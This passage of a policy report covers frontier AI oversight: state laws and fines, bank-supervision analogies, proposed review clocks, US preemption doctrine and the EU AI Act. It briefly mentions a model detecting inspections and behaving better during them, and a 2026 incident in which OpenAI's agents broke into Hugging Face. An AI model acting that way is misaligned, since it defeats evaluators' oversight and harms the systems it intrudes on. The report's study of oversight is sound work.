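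New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, although the audits don't start until 2028. In September 2026, California passed the first law on standards for such audits, according to The News International.

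Unlike the accord, SB 53 and the RAISE Act create a public body that a company must answer to. Officials can publish, investigate and ask a court for a fine, but the fines are small, and neither law lets officials halt a model.

| | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of it | Time needed to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest company above the revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
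| OpenAI in 2025 | About $13 billion | 0.008% | 40 minutes |

OpenAI has grown since, so the fine is now an even smaller share of its revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On turnover of $13 billion, the maximum would be $390 million.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the law. Suppose reporting an incident would delay a release at a cost of $20 million, and the state has a one-in-four chance of discovering an unreported incident. Under California's limit of $1 million per violation, the expected fine is at most $250,000, so the company saves money by not reporting. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to deter it. Even 20 violations at California's limit would cost OpenAI only about 0.15% of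 its 2025 revenue.

This calculation leaves out the consequences that companies probably fear more. An employee who knows about the incident may report it. A court may treat a developer's failure to follow its safety framework as evidence of carelessness in a lawsuit worth far more than the fine. Investors may sue over false statements. The $1 million fine therefore matters mainly because it gives the Attorney General a reason to demand documents. It has much less effect on a developer that honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it, because the laws largely let developers decide what their frameworks contain.

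### Bank supervision as a model

Amodei cited banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the comparison but argue that Anthropic left out what makes bank supervision work.

A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor because they disagree. The supervisor's responses escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows in advance what comes next. At the highest levels, the supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend, demand more capital or withdraw a licence. It uses the milder responses constantly, and they work because it can resort to the stronger ones.

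For AI, the paper proposes that all participating laboratories pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A supervisory team inside each laboratory would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Its power to stop would cover a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. Whoever held that power would not report to the chief executive. The laboratory could begin by publishing who holds each power and who can override them. A contract would then create the power to stop, and a statute would eventually make it binding on everyone.

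Banking also offers a precedent for this order of events. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed the examination. Expulsion harmed a bank because members needed one another to settle payments every day. AI laboratories have no comparable need for one another, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers apply the pressure by making supervision a condition of doing business with them.

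The paper's outline for the independent body limits each contributor to 20% of the common fund. If five laboratories paid equal shares and one left, the other four would each supply 25%, which is over the limit. The outline therefore relies on investors to contribute as well. Even a smaller share can be dangerous. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15% of the fees that funded its federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to a Senate subcommittee's 2011 report. The subcommittee found that the supervisor had spotted serious problems for years without forcing the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the supervisor.

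The paper's other main proposal has no equivalent in banking. For each new generation of its models, a laboratory would publish two clocks. One shows how long the system took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release. The other shows how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review that the independent body defined before the work began. The laboratory would also state in advance what must be complete before it takes the next major step.

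If a company finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each, then by the end of the second year the company has built eight models and the team has reviewed five. The first verdict arrives four months after the model is finished, and the eighth will arrive eleven months after. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that a company carries forward in this way "review debt". A second team would clear the backlog, but each verdict would still arrive a month after the company had finished the next model, unless reviews became faster or the company paused development.

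The proposal does not treat the ratio between building time and review time as a measure of safety, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. A laboratory could also start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it ends early. The supervisor would therefore keep the raw logs and record the building time in stages. The completion rule matters more than either clock, because without it a company could publish a growing gap and carry on without fixing it.

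The designs look like this side by side:

| Overseer | Who chooses and funds it | What it sees | What it may publish | What it can stop | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | The accord sets no rule | Nothing | The company's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it; donors fund it | Much of what an employee sees | Conclusions, after redactions | Nothing | Its own board; Anthropic can end its access |
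| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chooses them | Material within an agreed scope | Findings, after redactions and possible delays | Nothing | Their own boards; OpenAI sets the protocols |
| Verification organisation | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | What the statute requires | Depends on the statute | Nothing itself, but a regulator can act on its findings | The government that licenses it |
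| California and New York officials | The state | Frameworks and incident reports | Annual reports | Nothing, but they can seek fines | Legislature and courts |
| Supervisor in Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal | An independent body, from a common fund | Full decision records and models | Public summaries and both clocks | A published list of actions | The independent body |
| Bank supervisor | The state, often from a levy on banks | Almost anything it asks for | Usually little | Products, dividends and the licence itself | Legislature and courts |

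### Credit Suisse, Arthur Andersen and Boeing

Credit Suisse's supervisor, the Swiss authority FINMA, had nearly everything that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. In its December 2023 report on the bank's collapse, FINMA said that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. The bank still had to be rescued over a weekend in March 2023. FINMA said that it needed stronger tools, including the power to fine banks. A year after FINMA's report, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put the main blame on the bank's managers, but it also criticised FINMA for relaxing a capital requirement in 2017 and found its supervision only partly effective.

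Supervision that escalates in steps can therefore fail partway. An overseer that has found 382 problems at a bank, as FINMA did at Credit Suisse, and watched the bank survive each of them may conclude that it will survive the next one too. This also complicates the case for giving overseers the power to stop an activity, because officials are more reluctant to use stronger powers. FINMA could have withdrawn Credit Suisse's licence, but the bank had huge international obligations, and closing it might have caused the panic FINMA was trying to prevent. A shorter, less disruptive stop, such as suspending one AI training run for two weeks, would be easier to use.

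Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is a warning about auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit. The Powers report, by a special committee of Enron's board, found that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships at the centre of the scandal, on top of its normal audit fees. The report concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also gave independent directors the choice of auditor and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay for their own audits.

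Like the 2002 law, the White House accord provides for independent directors, but it lacks the law's public inspectors and its ban on auditors providing other services. Under the accord, nobody outside the company checks the auditor, as the table above shows.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let certain Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report of 2020. The report also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

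Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the checker must be someone other than the company being checked. That is right about the original approval, but it does not explain why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash, in October 2018. The FAA's own analysts then estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency was legally separate from Boeing and could have grounded the aircraft that day, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash, in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. Nobody had decided beforehand what estimate would trigger a grounding. The completion rule in the two-clocks proposal would fill that gap for AI.

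### Where laboratories differ from banks

Bank supervisors can monitor capital ratios, which compare a bank's cushion against losses with the risks it has taken. These ratios are imperfect, but supervisors can draw on decades of failures to judge what ratio is too low. There is no equivalent measure for a frontier model, so an embedded team may see everything and still not know whether it should be alarmed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

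Banks also depend on the state every day. They need a licence to take deposits, insurance for those deposits, and a central bank that will lend to them in a panic. In return, they accept intrusive supervision. A laboratory needs electricity, chips and customers. A supervisor could withhold little that it needs, apart from government contracts and export permissions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the analogy with bank supervision fails at borders, since supervision remains mostly national. The analogy is also weaker where harm is irreversible, because a government can close a bank and repay its depositors but cannot recall published model weights. Unlike a bank's loan book, a model may also detect an inspection and behave better during it.

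Gyges has a point about staffing, since six METR employees are few for a company of Anthropic's size, but more inspectors would not solve all of these problems. In 2012, when traders at JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on complicated derivatives, *The New York Times* reported that roughly 110 federal examiners were working inside the bank. They missed the danger because the trades were in an office they were not watching closely. An agreed scope like OpenAI's makes such blind spots more likely, because the company helps choose where the assessors look.

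Embedded assessors have one advantage over bank examiners. Bank examination findings are normally secret, so depositors and investors cannot act on them, but METR can tell the public when it disagrees with Anthropic, even if it cannot show all the evidence.

### Whether oversight changes conduct

Evidence from other industries favours inspection by people with power over the firms they inspect. California's workplace safety agency, whose inspectors could issue fines, chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% compared with similar firms that were not inspected. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared American banks that received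 more attention from supervisors with similar banks that received less. The more closely watched banks held safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less.

Promises without inspection have done worse. After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. Some companies may have joined to hide a bad record.

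AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained commitments from them to measures such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average company earned a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best, with 83%. On securing model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing. A company may do more than it discloses, particularly on security, so the scores are probably somewhat too low as a measure of conduct, but they are a fair measure of what an outsider could verify. The promises to pause that four leading developers later weakened or abandoned were also voluntary, and keeping them would have required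 a far greater sacrifice than publishing a document.

There is some evidence that outside review can change what a developer says. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review, saying it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. METR achieved this without any power to stop the company, apparently because Anthropic had agreed that the criticism would be public. But revising a risk report takes little effort. It is harder for a company to accept a finding that would delay a release while a rival ships, and in that case an assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI can still publish only what the company allows.

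## National and state authority in the United States

A valid federal law can displace, or "preempt", the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025 the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have tried to preempt state AI laws through Congress, an executive order, a federal agency and the courts. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law, and the main bills in the House had begun to protect stricter state rules instead of overriding them.

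### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. In the clearest cases, called express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the act left most state aviation law in place, including rules on damaged luggage and airport zoning.

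Courts can also find preemption that Congress never spelled out. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example, but states can still regulate nuclear plants for some other reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants until someone solved the problem of storing their waste, because the state had given an economic reason rather than a safety one.

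Conflict preemption overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. It is hard to predict when a court will find obstruction. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving out the airbag. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug label that federal regulators had approved, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. The Court treated the federal rule on restraints as a deliberate choice that states had to respect, and the rule on labels as a minimum that states could exceed.

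Congress can settle that question itself. It can make a federal rule a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also add a savings clause, which lists state laws that the statute leaves alone. Such a clause doesn't always protect them, since the statute in *Geier* had one for ordinary lawsuits and Honda still won.

Congress cannot order states to stop legislating. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, notes that a federal law can displace state law only if it regulates private parties. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), striking down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. But the same opinion approved of the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating air fares, because it gave airlines a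 right to set their own. Congress could probably draft a ban on state AI laws as a similar right for developers, so this limit may not be much of an obstacle.

Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has not legislated on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that states may not burden that trade too heavily. Courts strike down nearly every state law that favours local businesses over those from elsewhere. If a law treats both alike, a challenger has to show that its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

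It is difficult to show that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of the state's pork came from farms in other states. A similar challenge to California's SB 53 would probably fail too, because the law treats developers from every state alike and a frontier developer can write a safety framework far more easily than a pig farmer can rebuild a barn.

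### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order can preempt state law only if it rests on a statute or on one of the president's own constitutional powers, because the Constitution does not make executive orders themselves supreme over state law. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could ignore the instruction because Congress had never made the ruling binding in American courts.

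Federal agencies can preempt state law only by issuing binding rules on subjects Congress has authorized them to regulate. A policy statement is nonbinding guidance, so a state can keep enforcing its law until a court agrees with the agency.

The president has two indirect ways to put pressure on states. The Justice Department can sue a state if it can identify a federal law or constitutional provision that the state has broken. Agencies can attach conditions to federal grants if the statute that provided the money gives some basis for them. Either method can frighten legislators long before a judge decides whether its use is lawful.

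### From the moratorium to Executive Order 14365

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Bullock, it would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI, with no federal rules in their place. Supporters then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", exempted laws that apply to everyone, at one stage shortened it to five years, and tied it to new federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

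Republicans tried again in November by adding preemption to the annual defence bill. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). That attempt failed too, and on 11 December the president signed Executive Order 14365.

The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some of the money in BEAD, a federal programme that funds broadband networks, though only money meant for purposes other than building them. The president thereby revived a link between AI laws and broadband money that the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

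Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that the president's order cannot do so by itself. But most of the order directs federal officials to sue states and withhold money from them, and a state that wants to resist has to win each of those disputes separately.

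On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also argued that states should not penalise developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law. It accepted that states could keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated sexual images of children.

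### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was the law that supporters of preemption cited most often. It covered AI systems used in "consequential" decisions, such as those about housing, jobs, health care and education. It required extensive documentation and bias risk assessments, and it made developers as well as deployers take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. This was a large change for software suppliers, because discrimination law had mostly applied to the employer or landlord, and only after the harm had occurred.

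Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado's legislature replaced the Act with a milder law based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits may well have contributed to the Act's replacement, but Polis had doubts about the original from the day he signed it, and he had called a special session to amend it in August 2025, before the task force existed. That session only postponed the Act to 30 June 2026. The replacement came nearly seven weeks before that date, so the original never took effect and no judge ever ruled on the federal government's arguments against it.

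On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC proposed that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The theory, outlined in the December order, starts from the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a state law makes a developer alter accurate answers to avoid discriminatory results, the altered answers could deceive customers, and the developer would break federal law by obeying the state.

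This seems a weak argument against Colorado's original Act, because a developer could take reasonable care against discrimination without making its system give false answers. It would be stronger against a state law that required false answers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, which is correct as applied to a policy statement. The timing was also odd, since Colorado had replaced the Act seven weeks earlier.

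The campaign had not stopped states from legislating. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law that spring despite an industry request for a veto, and Illinois enacted its audit law in July. As of 29 November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling.

### From a freeze to a floor in Congress

Preemption through an ordinary bill needs support from both parties, because it takes 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. When Bullock wrote in late 2025, that meant winning over seven Democrats. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, looked for a Democratic partner for months before Lori Trahan agreed. LawAI, Bullock's institute, reports that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade her.

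Their draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would have barred for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In exchange, it would have required large frontier developers to plan for risks before releasing a model and to report serious incidents, and would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

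DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggested that the wording could preempt all three state frontier laws. This was uncertain because those laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and a state could argue that disclosure is not development. Bullock had already warned that three years might be too long to freeze state law, since ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote, and he suggested two years instead.

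When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, they dropped the freeze and used a narrower but permanent clause. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The bill's savings clauses would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' rules on their own use and purchase of AI.

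On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would use "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Ten days later she had still not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

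A federal floor would give the industry very little of what it wanted, because the stricter state rules it hoped to escape would stay in force. A developer that follows the federal rule will normally satisfy any weaker state rule anyway, so overriding the weaker rules would save it some paperwork at most.

### The case for one national rule

According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress has usually preempted state technology laws because conflicting rules were breaking up a national industry, a single state was setting policy for the others, or the subject needed federal expertise. Supporters of a national AI rule rely on all three reasons.

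Developers of frontier models spend enormous sums on training and then sell the same model in every state, so following one set of rules is cheaper for them than following fifty. The White House's description of AI as inherently interstate is therefore convincing for training, but much less so for use. An Ohio school that buys a tutoring system uses it to teach local pupils under state education law, and the state legislature may understand that setting better than Congress does.

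The next premise is that differing state laws are already costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so most of the saving disappears if state laws barely slow adoption. The estimate also rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

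The number of state laws is also a poor guide to how much they burden companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins of Carnegie cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, mostly on narrow subjects. Twenty-two states acted against sexual images made with AI, and sixteen set up bodies to study AI's effects. These laws place little burden on a company training a frontier model. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting rules had not arrived.

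The three frontier laws have made that conclusion slightly outdated, but different rules do not always conflict. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline.

Separate audits would be more expensive. Suppose all 50 states required their own, at $2 million each. OpenAI would pay $100 million a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, but a developer with revenue of $500 million would pay 20% of it. States could avoid most of this expense by accepting one another's audits. If they refused, the patchwork argument would become quite strong, mainly because of the burden on OpenAI's smaller rivals.

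Supporters of preemption also worry that California will end up setting AI rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote for its legislators. The worry has a basis, because many leading developers have their headquarters in California and companies often apply one state's requirements nationwide.

Congress has overridden an unusual state law before. In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw from this a fairly demanding test for when Congress should override a state's rule, which must be unusual, bad policy, and likely to become the national standard. Vermont's law arguably met all three conditions, since most experts saw no added danger in the food and about half the states were considering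 similar labels. SB 53 probably sets a national standard in practice, but New York and Illinois have chosen similar rules, and requiring developers to publish a safety framework is hard to call bad policy.

Security is the best of the three reasons. Federal agencies have classified intelligence, and CAISI has testers whom a state would struggle to hire. It would be wasteful, and possibly dangerous, for fifty state offices to hold the details of how a model could help someone make a weapon. These concerns support federal testing and strict rules on who sees the results, but they do not support stopping a state from requiring a company to publish its safety policy, since that involves no classified information.

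### The case for state authority

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" for policies that the rest of the country might copy. Bullock thinks this matters especially for a new technology, because nobody can predict which problems will turn out to be local. His example is electricity, which towns regulated before states began taking over in 1907. Congress added federal control of interstate wholesale power in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to regulate it. If Congress had banned state regulation in the 1880s, federal officials might have had to license electricians.

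The argument that states can serve as laboratories for policy works well for uses of AI. If Utah and Nevada set different rules for therapy chatbots, researchers can compare what happens to patients in each state. The argument works less well for frontier models. When a developer follows the strictest state's rule everywhere, researchers have no state with different practices to compare, and catastrophes are too rare to compare across states anyway. States can still learn simpler lessons from one another, such as whether a reporting form is clear or an audit can finish on time.

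States have also moved faster than Congress. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Moving quickly has drawbacks, as Colorado showed when it passed a law that its own governor disliked and then spent two years changing it. But Colorado corrected the law before it applied to anyone. A bad federal law would be harder to repeal, and companies in every state would have to comply with it in the meantime.

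The third argument is that state laws push Congress to act. Carmakers opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes, but began asking for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own limits. Food manufacturers did the same when states threatened to set their own rules for nutrition labels, and Congress responded with tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Bullock infers that a moratorium would have been self-defeating for anyone who sincerely wanted federal rules later, because an industry already free of state regulation has little reason to accept federal regulation.

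Pressure on Congress does not guarantee a good result. Vermont's law led to a weaker national standard, and the industry could use fear of a patchwork of state laws to obtain a weak federal AI law that bars states from setting stricter rules. State authority is therefore a check on federal inaction mainly while states keep the power to go further. An incident in the summer of 2026 gives some support for letting them keep it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's law had a gap, but the state's Attorney General could still investigate under other powers, whereas Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier models.

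These arguments favour federal responsibility for frontier development, but only once federal duties exist. They also suggest that a federal ceiling suits some duties better than others. A ceiling makes sense for the format of an incident report, since additional state versions of the form would protect nobody. It makes much less sense for the safety measures themselves, because states could not raise them if Congress set them too low. Bullock similarly proposes that preemption should cover roughly the same subjects as the federal rules that replace state law. A federal whistleblower law would then displace state whistleblower laws for AI workers, but not state rules on self-driving cars.

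### An annual audit required by a state

Suppose Congress passes a frontier AI law, and Oregon then requires every frontier developer selling models there to hire an outside auditor once a year. Whether Oregon can enforce this requirement depends on the preemption clause Congress chose.

| Federal clause | Can Oregon enforce its audit law? |
|---|---|
| A ceiling on all duties about catastrophic risk | No, even if federal law requires no audit |
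| The three-year freeze in the June draft | Probably not until the freeze ends |
| Section 9(b) of the July FRONTIER Act | Almost certainly not |
| The floor in Trahan's November summary | Yes, if the law is "more protective" |

Under a ceiling, Oregon loses even if its audits would have caught dangers that nobody else was looking for. If federal law required an identical audit, Congress could still let Oregon help enforce it, as Congress let states do with food labels. The June draft leaves more room for argument. The developer would say that the law regulates development, because auditors examine how it trains and tests models. Oregon would say that the law regulates companies selling a product in the state. The developer has the better argument, because such an audit is mostly about development.

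Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) is much clearer. It lists third-party audits as one of its three subjects, and no savings clause covers Oregon's law. That law applies specifically to AI developers, so it is not generally applicable. It also does not concern minors or regulate deployers.

Oregon could still require audits of some developers through its own purchasing. The bill lets states set rules for the AI systems they buy, so Oregon could refuse to buy from a developer that had not passed an audit. Developers that wanted to sell to Oregon's agencies would then have to hire an auditor, but others could ignore the rule.

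Illinois is a harder case than Oregon because it passed its audit law before Congress acted. The bill bars "new" obligations but doesn't define "new" in the sections where one would expect a definition. Illinois would argue that the word means enacted after the federal law, so its audit law still applies. A developer would answer that the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense for laws that already exist. On that reading, an obligation is new if federal law does not already impose it.

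The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office supports the developer, because it describes the clause as aimed at state laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Judges give such summaries limited weight, and many would rely only on the text. Illinois' law takes effect in 2027 but its audits start in 2028, so if Congress passed the bill between those dates, the parties could also argue about whether the audit obligation already existed.

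The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties. The July bill requires an annual audit only of a developer that, with its affiliates, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, but Section 9(b) protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company that trained a frontier model for $800 million would face no federal audit, and no state could require one. Under Bullock's principle, Congress should either require an audit of that company or allow Oregon to require one.

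### Deciding which law is more protective

Oregon's audit requirement would survive most easily under a floor if federal law required no audits. But the July bill did require them, and if the revised bill does too, a court would have to compare the two audits. Suppose the federal audit happens once a year and finds a serious fault 80% of the time, while Oregon requires a cheaper audit every six months that finds the fault half the time.

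Two of Oregon's audits would find the fault in 75% of cases if their errors are independent. The federal audit catches slightly more faults, but Oregon's audits catch half of them six months earlier. A judge who treats the laws as alternatives could reasonably prefer either. If the developer has to undergo both, however, the chance of finding the fault rises to 95%, so Oregon's law clearly adds protection. The second comparison is more sensible because a floor would normally leave the developer subject to both laws. But nearly any extra duty would pass it, however little that duty achieved for its cost.

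Some duties could reduce protection. If Oregon made companies publish their full audit reports, the public would learn more about the companies' failings, but people planning to steal a model would learn about them too. A court would also need to know whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. If it compared single provisions, Oregon could be left with a law its legislature never voted for, one that kept the six-monthly audits but not the publication rule.

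A federal judge in Oregon would probably answer these questions first, after a developer sued the state's attorney general. Appeals from Oregon and California go to one federal appeals court, while appeals from New York and Illinois go to two others. These courts could interpret the same words in the federal law differently, leaving developers with a new patchwork of rules across states until the Supreme Court stepped in.

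Congress could instead give the decision to an agency, as it did with car emissions. California may set its own limits if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver, and the statute requires the state's standards to be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate". That wording means the two sets of standards are compared as a whole, but the decision is still political. The first Trump administration withdrew a waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2025 Congress passed resolutions overturning several waivers. An AI official in the Commerce Department would face similar pressure from a president who thought state laws were too strict.

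Federal medical privacy law is a better model. It sets a minimum that states may exceed, and its regulations define when a state rule is "more stringent", for example because it gives patients greater access to their own records. An AI statute could do the same for audits by listing the changes that count as more protective, such as testing more often, covering more developers or giving the auditor more access. It could leave publication off the list and set one national rule for what companies may redact.

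## Union and national authority in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bars member states from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems, except those the Act allows. It allows a few, such as laws that give workers more protection when their employers use AI. The Act centralises enforcement much less than rule-making. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most of the systems that people build with them.

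### What the treaties let the Union do

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties, a principle called conferral. No treaty article mentions AI, so lawmakers based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help goods and services move between member states. Article 1 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, therefore lists the aim of improving "the functioning of the internal market" before health, safety and fundamental rights.

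The reasoning is that a company selling CV-sorting software would need several versions of it if Spain, Poland and Sweden had different rules. When the Union removes such an obstacle to trade, it may also set a high level of protection. But the power has limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising because Article 114's predecessor gave the Union no general power to regulate markets and parts of the ban did not help trade. The AI Act is less open to such a challenge, since software crosses borders easily and some states were already considering their own laws.

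Under a second principle, subsidiarity, the Union should act only if member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves and the Union can do better. Regulation of frontier models easily meets this test, because one good evaluation of a model is useful in all 27 countries. It is less obvious that the Union can judge better than Portuguese authorities how a Portuguese employer treats job applicants.

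Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the "sole responsibility of each Member State", so the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, whoever built it. A contractor's targeting software is outside the Act, but the Act would apply if the police later used the software to investigate burglaries. If a European army had a dispute with a supplier like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Act would do little to govern how the army could use the model. But states' power to invoke national security has limits. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments made phone companies keep or hand over customers' data for security reasons.

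### Who supervises what

| Body | Main task | Can it give companies binding orders? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, a part of the Commission | General-purpose models and some systems built on them | Yes |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems | Yes, in their own country |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems used by EU institutions | No companies to order, but it supervises the institutions |
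| AI Board, with a representative of each member state | Coordination and advice | No |
| Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts | Advice, and alerts about dangerous models | No |

Market surveillance authorities are the inspectors who take unsafe products off the market, and the Act gives them AI systems too.

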